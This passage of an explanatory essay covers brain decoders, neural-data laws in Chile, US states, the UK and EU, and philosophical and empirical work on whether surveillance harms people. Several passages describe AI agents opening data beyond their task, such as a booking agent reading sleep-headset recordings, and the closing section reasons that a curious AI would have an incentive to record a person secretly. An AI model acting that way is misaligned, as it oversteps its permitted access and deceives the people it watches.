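The need for surgery protects healthy people, because hardly anyone gets an implant without meaning to, but it protects patients less. One of Kunz's participants used his implant at home to talk and to control a computer. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* reports that the researchers saved data from all his sessions to train later decoders, except when he turned on a "privacy mode" during personal use. He could therefore keep a conversation out of the training data and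 still use the implant to speak. A company that required patients to share all their data would force them to choose between privacy and speech.

EEG reveals little about what someone is thinking, but people could wear the sensors all day. Discover magazine reports that Apple has patented earbuds with EEG sensors. Someone wearing them to listen to music would not have to lie still, train a decoder or even think about the recording.

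### Whether cooperation still protects people

Sankaran and Chiong argue that the surveillance risk depends on which signals a decoder reads. Signals in the brain areas that control the mouth and tongue usually become strong only when someone tries to speak, so a decoder that relies on them mostly picks up what a person intends to say. Signals that represent meaning are also active while someone watches a film or thinks privately. Tang's decoder reads meaning, so it carries a greater risk even though it requires no surgery.

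The results from Kunz's participants weaken this distinction. A decoder trained only on attempted speech could also decode inner speech better than chance, because the two produce similar patterns. Kunz and colleagues also found a difference in the brain's overall activity between attempted and inner speech. When they trained a decoder to treat inner speech as silence, it ignored inner speech and still decoded attempted speech just as well, though they have not tested this in real time.

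They also tested a password for people who want to communicate through inner speech. The device decodes nothing until the user silently says a chosen keyword, and in a test with one participant it responded correctly 98.75% of the time. Both safeguards depend on whoever controls the software. The labeled recordings used to train a program to ignore inner speech could also train it to detect inner speech.

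Decoding whole sentences still requires a person's cooperation. None of these studies could turn free private thought into reliable text, and people can resist decoding by keeping their attention elsewhere. But to do so they must know they are being recorded and keep up the effort, which might be manageable for an hour in a scanner but not for a day with a headset on. Tang told Discover that nobody knows how much information these scans contain, and does not want to give people "a false sense of security".

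Passive interfaces need even less cooperation. Someone who refuses to answer a question about a politician would still find it hard not to react to the politician's face. Zander warns that social networks could exploit such unconscious reactions to manipulate people's political opinions, and doubts that regulation alone would stop them. The devices could make this possible without decoding any words, because a platform that knew which posts made someone anxious could show them more of those posts.

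A decoder can also harm people who successfully resist it. If an uncooperative suspect produces a useless recording, the language model may still write a plausible sentence, and an investigator might mistake it for the suspect's thought. Tang compares this risk to polygraphs, which seem to measure anxiety rather than lying and have contributed to miscarriages of justice. Running the decoder on random noise, as some researchers do, would show how readily it invents sentences, but an investigator would have to know to ask for that test.

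### Whether brain data improves a model of someone's values

As of 2024, Mineault and colleagues had seen no clear demonstration that training on brain data improves an AI in a way directly relevant to safety. The decoders from 2025 and 2026 do not provide one, because their makers scored them on words, letters and scenes. If a decoder outputs the sentence "I want to move to Spain", an AI learns nothing it could not have learned by asking the person, and the decoded sentence may contain errors.

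Brain data would also have to compete with behavioral data on price. Mineault and colleagues estimate that speech conveys about 39 bits of information a second and many other kinds of behavior at most about 10. The best speech implant in their comparison reached about 13, and fMRI about 7. Suppose an hour of scanning costs $500 and an hour of a volunteer's time at a keyboard costs $15. The scan would then provide about 50 bits per dollar at 7 bits a second, compared with 2,400 for the keyboard at 10 bits a second. Gwern likewise suspects that developers can usually get better results from more ordinary data.

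The comparison counts all bits equally, but a few bits about someone's motives might be worth more than thousands about their typing. Mineault and colleagues therefore see a second case for brain data, when behavior cannot reveal the information at all. That could include a feeling that a person can't put into words and might be glad for an AI to understand. It could also include a feeling they have decided to keep to themselves, and the AI could not distinguish the two from a recording alone.

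Researchers could test the idea by asking people to make a series of decisions and, a month later, to say which ones they regretted. One model would predict the regrets from people's choices and their answers to questions, and another would also use recordings of their brain activity as they decided. If the recordings improved the predictions, they would contain some information about the difference between what people choose and what they want. The researchers would still have to assume that people judge better a month later than when they decided, and brain recordings can't establish whether they do.

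## Laws on brain data

Several governments now give special protection to neural data, information produced by measuring the activity of a person's nervous system. Their laws treat a brain recording as more private than a heart rate or a shopping list. Critics doubt that this distinction can last, because an AI may be able to infer the same facts about a person from any of the three.

### Girardi v. Emotiv

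A 2021 amendment to Chile's constitution requires legislators to take particular care to protect people's brain activity and any information from it. Guido Girardi, one of the senators who proposed the amendment, later brought the case that tested it. Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino (2024), in *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity*, call the ruling the world's first judgment on brain data.

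Girardi had bought an Insight, a wireless EEG headset made by the San Francisco company Emotiv. According to the ruling by Chile's Supreme Court (2023), he accepted the company's terms and chose the free license, which, unlike the paid PRO license, did not let him export recordings of his own brain. Emotiv stored the recordings in its cloud, and Girardi complained that it would keep using brain data for research even after a user closed their account.

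Emotiv replied that Girardi had expressly consented, that he could withdraw his consent whenever he liked, and that the risks he listed, such as hacking and re-identification, were hypothetical. It said its research data were anonymous and therefore counted as statistics, which Chile's data protection law does not cover.

The court ruled for Girardi in August 2023. Under a separate Chilean law, scientists need a person's prior, express and informed consent to do research on them, and the court held that Emotiv could not avoid this by making the data anonymous. Accepting the terms of a purchase was not enough either, because Emotiv needed specific consent that stated the purpose of the research. By the same reasoning, a company could not train a brain decoder on its customers' recordings just because they had clicked "accept", at least if a court regarded the training as scientific research.

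The judges found that Emotiv had violated Girardi's constitutional rights to physical and mental integrity and to privacy. They ordered the company to delete his data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the headset. Girardi had also asked the judges to halt sales until Emotiv changed its privacy policy for all Chilean users, but they did not.

The health authority had already told the courts that the headset needed no authorization. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile's Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* reports that in 2024 the authority concluded the Insight was not a medical device, because Emotiv did not sell it for diagnosis or treatment. A bill to turn the constitutional amendment into detailed rules had passed the Senate but was still before the lower house in April 2026. Until it passes, no agency clearly supervises software that turns a recording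 into, say, a score for how well someone concentrates.

Some commentators think ordinary privacy law could have given Girardi much the same result. Cornejo-Plaza and colleagues agree that the court could have classified brain data as sensitive under existing law, but they also see a reason for separate rules. As methods improve, a recording may reveal more than it did at first, so a person who consents to storing it cannot know how much it will reveal.

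### What six American states protect

At least six US states have passed laws that protect neural data, mostly by adding it to the categories of sensitive data in an existing privacy law. *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025) compares the definitions in the first four laws, and a law firm's comparison on Mondaq describes the resulting duties. Cooley's *From Maple to Mind Taps* (2026) covers the fifth law, Vermont's.

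| State | Activity measured | Main limits | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Brain, spinal cord and other nerves | Covers only data that someone uses, or intends to use, for identification | Opt-in |
| California | Brain, spinal cord and other nerves | Excludes anything inferred from non-neural information; stricter rules apply only when a business infers characteristics of the person | Opt-out |
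| Connecticut | Brain and spinal cord | Excludes other nerves | Opt-in |
| Montana | Brain, spinal cord and other nerves | Excludes physical effects such as pupil size, movement and breathing | Opt-in, with separate consent for selling the data and some other uses |
| Vermont (from 2028) | Brain and spinal cord | Excludes other nerves; mostly applies to companies with sensitive data on at least 3,000 consumers | Opt-in, and the use must be "reasonably necessary" |

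Colorado's and California's definitions both begin with measurements of the "central or peripheral nervous system", but the same headset can fall under one state's rules and not the other's, depending on how it is used. Suppose a student wears an EEG headset while studying, and an app estimates how well the student is concentrating. California's stricter rules apply because the app infers something about the student from brain activity. Colorado's probably don't, because nobody is using the recording "for identification purposes". If the app instead used the student's brain pattern as a password, Colorado's law would apply, but California's stricter rules might not, since recognizing the student is not obviously the same as inferring a characteristic.

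Victory points out that companies rarely use neural data to identify people, so Colorado's law may cover very little. Montana's law may also cover less than legislators intended. They added neural data to a genetic privacy law but left it applying only to organizations that offer genetic tests or handle genetic data, so it may not cover a headset maker that does neither.

Data from a wristband that reads nerve signals in the arm would fall under California's definition but not Connecticut's or Vermont's, which cover only the central nervous system. Victory doubts, however, that anyone can fully separate central nervous system signals from those of other nerves.

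Typing shows why it is hard to decide how broadly to define neural data. The brain sends signals through the nerves to the fingers, so a very broad definition would make every keyboard a source of neural data. A narrow definition would cover a sentence that Meta's decoder recovers imperfectly from a brain scan, but not a perfect copy of the same sentence from a program that logs keystrokes. The keystrokes may still count as personal data, but they would get weaker protection.

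### What consent allows an AI developer to do

Most of these laws would let a developer train an AI on brain recordings from people who had agreed to it. Even with consent, Vermont's law lets a company use neural data only as far as reasonably necessary for the purposes for which it collected the data. Cooley thinks a company that sells a focus-training app could credibly argue for using its customers' recordings to improve that app's own AI, although the law does not address this. The company could not normally give the recordings to another company to train an unrelated model.

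A company might try to avoid the limit by listing AI training among its purposes from the start. Cooley calls this a far more difficult question and advises companies to consult a lawyer first. If courts allowed it, the necessity test would protect people only from companies that hadn't listed AI training from the start.

Vermont's attorney general will enforce the law, and consumers cannot sue under it. Until July 2029, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed. A month before that law, the Vermont legislature passed H.814. As introduced, H.814 would have stopped devices from bypassing a person's conscious decisions without consent, but legislators removed that rule before the final vote. The final version recognizes a right to mental privacy, with no penalties attached, and orders a study due in January 2027.

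### Federal and international proposals

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. Antonopoulos explains in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies whose handling of neural data is unfair or deceptive, but only case by case, and that it cannot regulate medical devices. The MIND Act, a bill that three senators introduced in September 2025, would direct the commission to study neural data and recommend how to govern them, but would not itself restrict companies. Another federal bill, the SECURE Data Act, could matter more because, according to EPIC's *Delaware Expands Privacy Law, Charting Path for Other States* (2026), it would prevent states from passing stronger privacy laws.

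UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on neurotechnology in 2025. Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts?* (2026) explains that the recommendation gives governments a common standard for writing their own laws but forbids nothing by itself. The recommendation relies heavily on informed consent but warns that employees may not be free to refuse. *Who Owns Digital Thoughts?* adds that consent may protect people poorly when software makes guesses about their mental states that they can neither understand nor control.

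In March 2026 the UK's privacy regulator commissioned a jury of 20 members of the public to deliberate on neurotechnology, and it published their report in July. According to Mondaq, the jurors were surprised that British law does not automatically put brain data in its most protected category. They wanted a new legal category, opt-in consent and limits on collecting brain data from children, and they strongly opposed using it to target advertising. They also doubted that people at work could withdraw consent in practice. The jury was too small to represent the country. Ministers could act on its main request without a new act of Parliament, because they already have the power to add new types of data to the protected list.

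In September 2026 the European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission, argued in *Governing neuro-AI* (Ethics Advice Mechanism) that rules about individuals' data are not enough. The group wants governments to look at the whole system through which companies collect and reuse brain data, including the devices, AI models, cloud services and business practices. It is especially concerned about systems that both interpret a person's mental state and respond to it, since each response can change the state that the system measures next. A law that required consent only for the first recording would not address this feedback. The group's advice is not binding.

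### Solove's argument that neural data are not enough

The law professor Daniel Solove thinks laws on neural data are necessary but cannot protect the privacy of the mind. In *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* (October 2026), he criticizes definitions of neural data that leave out nerves beyond the brain and spinal cord, but his larger objection is that widening them would not be enough. The mind and body are closely connected, so measurements of the body can reveal mental activity, and AI can also infer a great deal about someone's mind from data unrelated to nerves.

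A second essay that month applies the argument to privacy law in general. Solove (2026), in *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law*, recalls that the retailer Target identified pregnant customers from purchases such as unscented lotion, cotton balls and vitamins. None of these items is sensitive, and the customers thought they were telling Target only what they had bought. Solove draws two conclusions:

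- Consent fails, because people agree to share the data that a notice describes and not what an AI will later infer from them.
- Lists of sensitive data fail, because an AI can work out something on the list from things that are not on it. If legislators put everything revealing on the list, it would include almost everything.

Solove supports this with studies of Facebook likes, in which programs correctly inferred people's race 95% of the time, political party 85% and drug use 65%. As in the SensorFM tests, these figures come from comparing pairs of people, so guessing would be right half the time and the result for drug use is weak. But the programs needed no sensor, and ordinary text is at least as revealing, since language models can guess someone's city from a few forum posts.

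National Law Review's *Adding to the Count* (2026) notes that Vermont's definition of personal data includes inferences. Delaware's law, which Governor Matt Meyer signed in September 2026, goes further. From January 2027, it will require opt-in consent for neural data and treat an inference as sensitive when a company uses it to "reveal or identify" a sensitive category, according to Delaware News' *Governor Meyer Signed Historic Data Privacy Legislation*. Pregnancy is one of these categories, so a shop in Delaware would have to ask customers before inferring their pregnancies the way Target did.

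Delaware's rule still depends on a list. If an AI inferred from someone's messages that they were bored with their marriage, the inference might not reveal anything on that list. It would concern their mind, but it would not be neural data, because nobody had measured their nerves. Morrison Foerster's *Emerging Trends as Neural Data Legislation Gains Momentum Across the States* reports that some bills in other states would close this gap by counting information derived from behavior as neural data. That would bring back the problem of the keyboard.

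### The case that brain signals are special

Supporters of separate rules argue that people have less control over their brain activity than over other data. The British jurors reached a strong consensus on this point. Someone hiding a pregnancy can pay cash for vitamins, and someone with an unpopular opinion can avoid posting it, but nobody can decide not to react to a face or a price. *Is Your Neural Data Part of Your Mind?* (Wajnerman Paz, 2021) describes a proposal from the Morningside Group, a consortium of experts, that the law treat neural data like a bodily organ. Most countries let people donate a kidney but not sell one. If the same rule applied to brain recordings, an AI developer could not buy them even from willing sellers.

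In a news article reposted by SoylentNews (2026), Duke University professor Nita Farahany says that data about what people think and feel are the most intimate of all, and that legislators could agree on rules for such data even while they disagree about privacy in general. Anna Wexler, who also studies neurotechnology, counters that neural data cannot yet reveal private thoughts, and that anything they do reveal today can be learned in other ways.

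Wexler is mostly right about current consumer headsets, which reveal far less than a phone does. Decoders are improving quickly, though, and a company can keep today's recordings and decode them when better software exists. A trade is also easier to restrict before many companies depend on it.

The argument from control is weak for a different reason, which is that it applies to more than the brain. People cannot choose their heart rate or pupil size, and they cannot change the way they walk for long. If lack of control is what matters, the law should protect all involuntary signals from the body. Montana's law does nearly the opposite by excluding pupil size and breathing. Target's customers chose what to buy, but they had no more control over what the company inferred from their purchases than someone wearing a headset would have over what was inferred from its data.

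Narrow rules may still be worth having because legislators can get them signed into law. In the fall of 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have banned the sale of all sensitive personal information. Mondaq's *California's Fall 2026 Privacy Roundup* (2026) reports that he supported the bill's aim but considered the ban "a step too far". At about the same time he signed a narrower ban on collecting neural data at work.

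### Regulating uses instead of sources

If an AI can reach the same conclusion from a headset, a wristband or an inbox, the law could restrict how people use the conclusion, whatever data it came from. José Muñoz, who contributed to a legal brief on Girardi's side, proposes this in The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it's used, not where it's from* (2026). Muñoz is mainly concerned about basic research. A law based on the data's source puts a memory researcher under the same rules as an advertiser because both use brain recordings, while a law based on how the data is used could exempt the researcher.

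AB 1883, the workplace ban that Newsom signed, combines both methods. According to Hunton's *California Enacts New Restrictions on AI-Based Employee Monitoring* (2026), from January 2027 employers may not use AI surveillance tools to collect neural data, a rule about the source of the data. They also may not use such tools to recognize, predict or infer employees' emotional states, whether the tool analyzes video, keystrokes or a pulse. The law has an exception for safety.

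The rule on emotions would cover inferences about feelings drawn from screen activity, which no definition of neural data includes. The general user model that read people's screens described one of them as "unhappy with their job". An employer in California would risk breaking the law if it ran such a program on its staff and the program produced that description. Meta's recording of its employees would probably have been legal, since its stated aim was to teach AI to use software, not to detect anyone's mood. The penalties are also small for a large company. At up to $500 per violation, an employer that monitored 10,000 people would owe at most $5 million if each person counted as one violation.

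Rules on how brain data is used can protect people from wrong inferences as well as correct ones. Alegre's *The United Nations Has Sounded the Alarm on Mind-Reading Tech* describes the case of Aditi Sharma, whom an Indian court convicted of murder in 2008 after a brain test that supposedly showed she had direct knowledge of the crime. In 2010, India's Supreme Court ruled against using such techniques in criminal trials. Such a rule protects a defendant even if the recording is useless and the software's result is baseless.

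The disadvantage of regulating uses of data instead of its collection is that uses are harder to see. An inspector can find out whether a company sells headsets, but cannot easily tell whether a model has learned to estimate customers' moods. A company allowed to collect any data can also leak it, as Meta did when it exposed its employees' data to the whole company. And training a general AI model prepares it for thousands of uses, many of which the developer has not thought of yet.

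The table shows what each approach would mean for a developer that wants a better model of people.

| Approach | What it would prevent | What it would still allow |
|---|---|---|
| Chile's ruling | Doing research on customers' brain recordings without specific consent | The same research with consent |
| Protecting neural data as a source, as in Connecticut | Training on brain recordings without opt-in consent | Inferring the same moods from messages or a pulse, subject to ordinary privacy rules |
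| Protecting sensitive inferences, as in Delaware | Inferring a pregnancy from purchases without opt-in consent | Inferring states of mind that are not on the list |
| Banning a use, as in California workplaces | Helping employers to infer their staff's emotions from any data | Offering the same tool to shops |

### An AI that collects data on its own initiative

These rules all apply to people and organizations, and none treats an AI as the one deciding to collect data, although AI agents already open confidential files that nobody told them to read. Suppose an agent booking someone's holiday opens recordings from their sleep headset, without being told to, to find out how well they sleep on planes. In Vermont, a company needs consent to process neural data, and Cooley describes no exception for software that acted unprompted. The agent's operator would probably be responsible if it is large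 enough for the law to apply.

That gives companies a reason to restrict their agents, which may be the laws' most useful effect on AI. But the laws are written for data collection that somebody plans in advance. Vermont requires a company to assess the risks of each use of neural data and to get specific, informed consent. An agent that chooses its sources as it works may open data that nobody planned for it to use, so the company cannot tell the user beforehand what the data will be used for. Consent to the use of whatever data the agent finds useful would hardly be specific.

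Rules on use work slightly better, because an agent that infers an employee's mood breaks California's rule whatever its reason or source of data. Someone still has to notice the violation, and fines work only when the owner can control the AI, so they would not restrain the superintelligence that Musk and Alexander argued about.

The British jurors thought it more realistic to require devices to encrypt brain data and store them locally than to expect users to understand consent forms. This protection does not depend on the AI or its owner obeying the law, because an ordinary agent cannot read a recording that never leaves the headset. The same requirement could apply to wristbands and bed sensors, so the law's exact definition of brain data would not matter much.

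## Whether being watched is a harm in itself

Keeping brain recordings on the headset makes sense if someone might misuse them. But if nobody ever would, it is less clear that recording a person harms them.

### The case that a machine's watching is harmless

In December 2005 President George W. Bush admitted that the National Security Agency had been listening in on Americans' communications without court orders. Richard Posner, then a federal judge, defended such programs in the Washington Post. *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis* (Posner, 2005) argued that a computer searching through people's data cannot invade their privacy, because it is not a sentient being. He thought such a search even protected privacy, since it kept most of the data from human readers. In his view, the only good reason to stop officers from reading the rest was that they might use it to blackmail or intimidate the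 government's opponents, which he considered unlikely because the US government could no longer keep such a scandal secret.

The argument extends easily to an AI that watches people to model them. Such an AI injures nobody, and it exposes nobody if it neither judges them nor tells anyone what it records. A neighbor who sees a man crying may think less of him or gossip about him, but a program that records his sleep does neither. An AI with a better model of the man could also give him better advice or notice that he is ill.

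Müller (2009), in *Would You Mind Being Watched by Machines?*, replied to Posner with a dilemma. If the machine understands what it reads, it has breached people's privacy just as a human reader would. If it doesn't understand, it can only flag possible suspects, and a person has to read their data to see whether the suspicion is justified. Müller thought computers did not understand anything, and pointed out that their flags proved little. A US list of terrorism suspects held 325,000 names for more than 200,000 people, nearly all of whom he thought must be innocent.

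The second half of this dilemma is weak, because officers read only the records that the computer flags. If it flags one person in a thousand, Posner can say that the other 999 kept their privacy. The first half matters more now than when Müller wrote. A language model can read someone's messages, conclude that they are unhappy at work and answer questions about them. Whether or not that counts as understanding, the model does what Müller thought required a human. The ACLU, an American civil liberties group, notes that a smarter eavesdropper takes in more, whether it is a person or a machine. So Posner's comparison with a simple search program becomes less convincing as AI improves.

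The security expert Bruce Schneier also says that collecting data matters even before a person looks at it. In *Surveillance by Algorithm*, he gives the example of a British spy agency that collected millions of webcam images from innocent Yahoo users. But someone could open those images later, so the example may show only that collection is dangerous, rather than harmful in itself.

A fair test of whether being watched is a harm in itself needs a case where the watching poses no other danger. Suppose an AI records everything Maria does at home for 30 years and builds an excellent model of her. It never helps her, hinders her or tells anyone what it has learned, and nobody else can access the recordings.

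### Four accounts of the harm

On the simplest account, watching harms people by changing what they do and think. If Maria knows about the AI, she may stop singing in the kitchen or looking up embarrassing symptoms. When people avoid lawful activities for fear of the consequences, researchers call this a chilling effect. In *Chilling Effects*, the legal scholar Penney (2025) sees such effects as a form of conformity, in which people do what they think others expect.

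On this account, Maria can be harmed even though the AI never acts, as long as she believes it is watching. If she never finds out, she isn't harmed. The account also has to explain why the change in her behavior is bad, since being watched can improve how people behave. *Big brother* (Seymour, McNicoll and Koenig-Robert, 2024) cites experiments in which people who felt watched gave more and were less likely to steal or litter. Maria's case is different because her singing and searches hurt nobody, so she gives up something she values and no one gains.

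Solove (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, sorts privacy problems into types instead of looking for one harm behind all of them. Time's *What Is ‘Privacy’* lists the 16 types in their four groups:

- Collection: surveillance and interrogation.
- Processing: aggregation, identification, insecurity, secondary use and exclusion.
- Dissemination: breach of confidentiality, disclosure, exposure, increased accessibility, blackmail, appropriation and distortion.
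- Invasion: intrusion and decisional interference.

Maria's AI tells nobody anything, so it does nothing in the third group, but it does conduct surveillance and aggregate what it records. If it hides, it also commits exclusion, since Maria cannot find out what it has recorded or correct it. Her case therefore resembles others that people already object to, but the taxonomy does not prove that the resemblance is enough to make the watching a harm. *Distinguishing Privacy Law* criticizes this approach for leaving unclear what the concept of privacy contributes. Posner could agree that the AI is conducting surveillance and still ask how Maria is worse off.

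A third account comes from republican philosophers (unrelated to the US political party), who hold that people are unfree when they are dominated, meaning at someone else's mercy. The usual example is a slave whose kind master never interferes but could start at any time. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit 2026) describes a view on which any degree of domination makes a person less free. *A republican account of the value of privacy* (Roberts 2015) applies the idea to people who have lost their privacy, including those who don't know it and have suffered no interference, as is the case for Maria if the AI hides from her.

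Whether the AI dominates Maria depends on why it never acts. If it runs in a sealed box and cannot use the recordings, it has no power over her, and on the republican account nothing is wrong. If it could use them but chooses not to, she depends on its continuing goodwill. According to IEET, Hoye and Monaghan prefer the republican account to traditional liberal theories of freedom, which they think do a poor job of explaining how surveillance makes people less free.

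Critics object that the mere possibility of interference cannot make someone unfree. *Being Free Feeling Free Race Gender and Republican Domination* reports their argument that a rogue police officer or a mugger could attack anyone, even in a society with good laws, so nobody would count as free. They think freedom depends on the probability of interference. If there is a 0.1% chance each year that the AI turns on Maria, the chance over 30 years is about 3%. On the critics' view, that risk makes her slightly less free, and she would lose nothing if it were zero.

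Republicans can reply that the law protects Maria against a mugger, while nobody can hold the AI to account. That is a good reply, but it makes the lack of control the problem, so a court or an off switch could make the AI acceptable even if it kept watching. The republican account also fits some AIs better than others. A superintelligence that could overpower everyone would dominate Maria whether or not it watched her, while a company's AI may have no power over her except through what it knows.

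The fourth account holds that it is wrong to access someone's thoughts without permission, whatever happens afterwards. In 2017 the ethicists Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed a human right to mental privacy. Nita Farahany has since argued for a broader right to cognitive liberty, meaning control over one's own brain and mental experiences. Many people similarly think it is wrong for a roommate to secretly read their diary, even if the roommate puts it back and never mentions it.

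A secret recording of Maria's brain would be wrong for the same reason. A record of when she opens the fridge would not be wrong for that reason, although an AI might infer from it that she is depressed. If every correct inference about someone's mind were a violation, a friend who noticed that Maria was sad would be violating her rights too. But the friend relies on what Maria lets people see, and she can hide her sadness from the friend by staying at home, which wouldn't hide it from an AI that records her there.

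| Account | If Maria knows about the AI | If she never finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Changed behavior and thought | Harm, if she holds back | No harm |
| Solove's taxonomy | Surveillance and aggregation | The same, plus exclusion |
| Domination | Wrong, if the AI could use what it knows | The same |
| Mental privacy | Wrong, if it reaches her thoughts without permission | The same |

People who think nothing can be bad for Maria unless it affects her experience will say that she isn't harmed if she never finds out, whatever the last three accounts imply. Her life feels exactly as it would have without the AI. To be consistent, they also have to say that the roommate who reads the diary does no harm, though they could still call reading it wrong for other reasons, such as the risk of discovery.

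### What people did after the Snowden leaks

Researchers can test the first account's claim that people behave differently because someone is observing them, an effect called reactivity. In June 2013, newspapers began publishing documents leaked by Edward Snowden that showed how widely the NSA monitored the internet. Penney's 2016 paper *Chilling Effects*, which has the same title as the later book, tested whether the news had put people off reading about terrorism.

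Penney took a list of terrorism-related terms that the US Department of Homeland Security monitors and found 48 matching Wikipedia articles, such as those on dirty bombs and suicide attacks. He counted their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014 and fitted the formula

views in month *t* = *a* + *bt* + *cD* + *ds*

Here *D* is 0 before the leaks and 1 afterwards, and *s* is the number of months since the leaks. The number *b* is the trend before June 2013, *c* is the sudden change in that month, and *d* is the change in the trend.

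The views fell immediately by more than 30%. Views of the article on Hamas had surged twice because of war in Gaza, so Penney also ran the analysis without it. Views of the other 47 articles had been growing by 41,421 a month. They dropped suddenly by 693,617, or about 24%, and then declined by 26,092 a month. Views of English Wikipedia as a whole also fell that June, by 15%, but soon began growing again. Penney therefore concluded that at least ten percentage points of the drop came from something other than background trends.

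To check that the topics were sensitive, Penney asked 415 internet users how likely they would be to avoid each one if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). That was higher than their other ratings but below the middle of the scale.

The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) praised Penney's study as careful but noted that its figures for the sensitive articles covered only desktop computers, at a time when readers were moving to phones. The statistician Alan Salzberg made a longer list of criticisms for the US government, which Wikipedia's owner was suing over NSA surveillance. *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019) pointed out that views peaked in April 2013, the month of the Boston Marathon bombing, and were already falling in May. The leaks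 came in June, so they cannot have caused a fall that had already begun. Penney's formula allowed for only one break, in June, so the end of an April surge could look like a reaction to the leaks. The formula also didn't account for the dip in reading every summer, when students are on vacation.

Salzberg's figures suggest that the move to phones explains part of the result. Phones accounted for 12% of Wikipedia views at the start of the study and 32% at the end. If total readership had stayed constant, desktop views would have fallen by about 23%, or slightly under 1% a month. That is too slow to explain the sudden drop, but it could explain more than half of the later decline. After roughly correcting for phones, Salzberg found no lasting fall in views through 2018.

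Penney and Salzberg were experts for opposing sides of the lawsuit. Salzberg's objections make it hard to trust Penney's estimate of the size of the drop, and even harder to believe that the drop lasted, but they don't show that nobody was put off. Penney cites a study by Marthews and Tucker that found a 5% fall in Google searches for sensitive terms after the leaks, though Salzberg notes that the effect shrank and lost statistical significance when the study accounted for more variables. Penney also cites Preibusch, who studied Bing searches and use of the privacy browser Tor and found that people's reactions "faded quickly". The leaks probably made some people more cautious for a while.

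### Experiments on being watched

Experiments can separate the effect of surveillance from the effects of other events, such as a bombing or a summer vacation. *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 827 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland. Every three days for six weeks, participants received a notification and a news article on a sensitive topic. Each time, they had a 70% chance of being randomly assigned a version that mentioned data tracking. For example, one group read about new abortion bans in US states, while the group assigned the tracking version read about women deleting period-tracking apps because of such bans.

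Participants then said how comfortable they would be sharing an opinion on the topic online. They could also search for information about it and, for some topics, answer a personal question. After they read about tracking, their comfort with sharing opinions was 0.17 points lower on a five-point scale. Their odds of searching fell by 13%, and their odds of answering the question fell by 23%. If someone would otherwise have searched 70% of the time, a 13% fall in the odds lowers that to about 67%.

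These effects are small, but the experiment only slightly increased people's sense of being watched, which averaged 3.77 on another five-point scale after articles about tracking and 3.69 after the others. Festic and colleagues point out that people already live with constant tracking, so the experiment measured only the effect of a reminder. In follow-up discussions with 33 participants, some said they held back more in daily life than in the study because they trusted the university running it. Still, participants who received more of the tracking articles were not clearly less comfortable overall. They were somewhat less likely to search, but not measurably less comfortable sharing opinions or less likely to answer personal questions.

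Festic and colleagues also list studies that found little or nothing. One tested whether teaching 500 mostly female Austrian students about data collection would make them more cautious, and found no significant effect. Another examined more than seven million comments on German Facebook pages before and after a law against online hate speech. A slightly larger share of comments disappeared after the law, but the number and tone of comments showed no further sign of self-censorship. By contrast, between 20% and 45% of Swiss internet users in a survey said they held back in various online activities. People may overstate how much surveillance affects them, or hold back in ways that researchers don't measure.

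An average can also hide a strong effect on a few people. In *Surveillance Silences the Informed*, Karpa reminded some survey respondents in Kazakhstan about surveillance. People who followed foreign media were normally more willing than others to answer questions, but they were the ones who answered less after the reminder. An AI that learned from such answers would miss the views of some of the most opinionated people, and more data from everyone else would not replace them.

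Surveillance may also affect things that people do not control. Seymour and colleagues tested how quickly students noticed faces. A flickering pattern shown to one eye at first hid a faint face shown to the other, and the students pressed a key as soon as they could see any part of the face. Some students did this alone. Others first saw live video of the testing room and then did the task with cameras pointed at their face, hands and body. The watched students noticed faces after 3.0 seconds on average, and the others after 3.8 seconds.

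The watched students might just have been trying harder for the cameras. To check, the researchers repeated the experiment with 42 new people and striped patterns instead of faces, and the cameras made no significant difference (3.81 seconds against 3.86). The watched students in the first experiment all believed the cameras had not affected their performance, and most felt only mildly watched. If the result is right, asking people whether surveillance affects them will miss some of its effects.

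The result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The paper is inconsistent about which group had 24 students and which had 30. It also reports excluding anyone who scored above 39 on a test of general anxiety, yet gives an average score of 47.9 for both groups. Even if watched people do notice faces sooner, that is not obviously bad for them. Seymour and colleagues suggest it might affect mental health, because some people with schizophrenia are unusually sensitive to being looked at, but the students' anxiety did not rise during the task.

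### Why a watcher would hide

Reactivity, the change in people's behavior when they know they are being watched, distorts the data an AI would use to predict them. Suppose Maria looks up health problems on 20% of evenings when she thinks she is unobserved, but only 14% when she knows an AI is recording. A model trained on the recordings will predict 14%. The AI cannot correct the error without knowing how Maria behaves when she thinks she is unobserved, and the most direct way to find out is to record her secretly.

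Scientists face the same temptation. Festic's team told participants that the study was about news consumption and revealed its real purpose only at the end. But an ethics board had approved the plan, and the participants knew they were in a study. An AI acting on its own might have no such board, and if it hides the recording from Maria to model her more accurately, she cannot agree to it or refuse.

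*Eye tracker as an implied social presence* notes that eye tracking is hard to do secretly and that people who know about the tracker look at things differently. The volunteer who wore camera glasses for 126 days may therefore have looked at the world a little differently, because the glasses also recorded gaze. People near a Wi-Fi router have no similar sign that it is being used to measure them.

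An AI could compromise by asking Maria's permission to record her at random times without telling her when. She would have agreed, and might behave naturally if the recordings were rare. But the philosopher Jeremy Bentham designed a prison, the panopticon, where guards could see any prisoner at any time, and he expected prisoners to always behave because they never knew when a guard was looking. If Bentham was right, random recording would change what Maria does even when the AI is not recording.

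An AI assistant that is always present, with its user's knowledge, doesn't need to know how the user behaves alone. It only has to predict what the user does in its presence, so open recording gives it the right data. An AI has the strongest incentive to hide if it wants to know how people behave when it isn't there, as a curious AI probably would.

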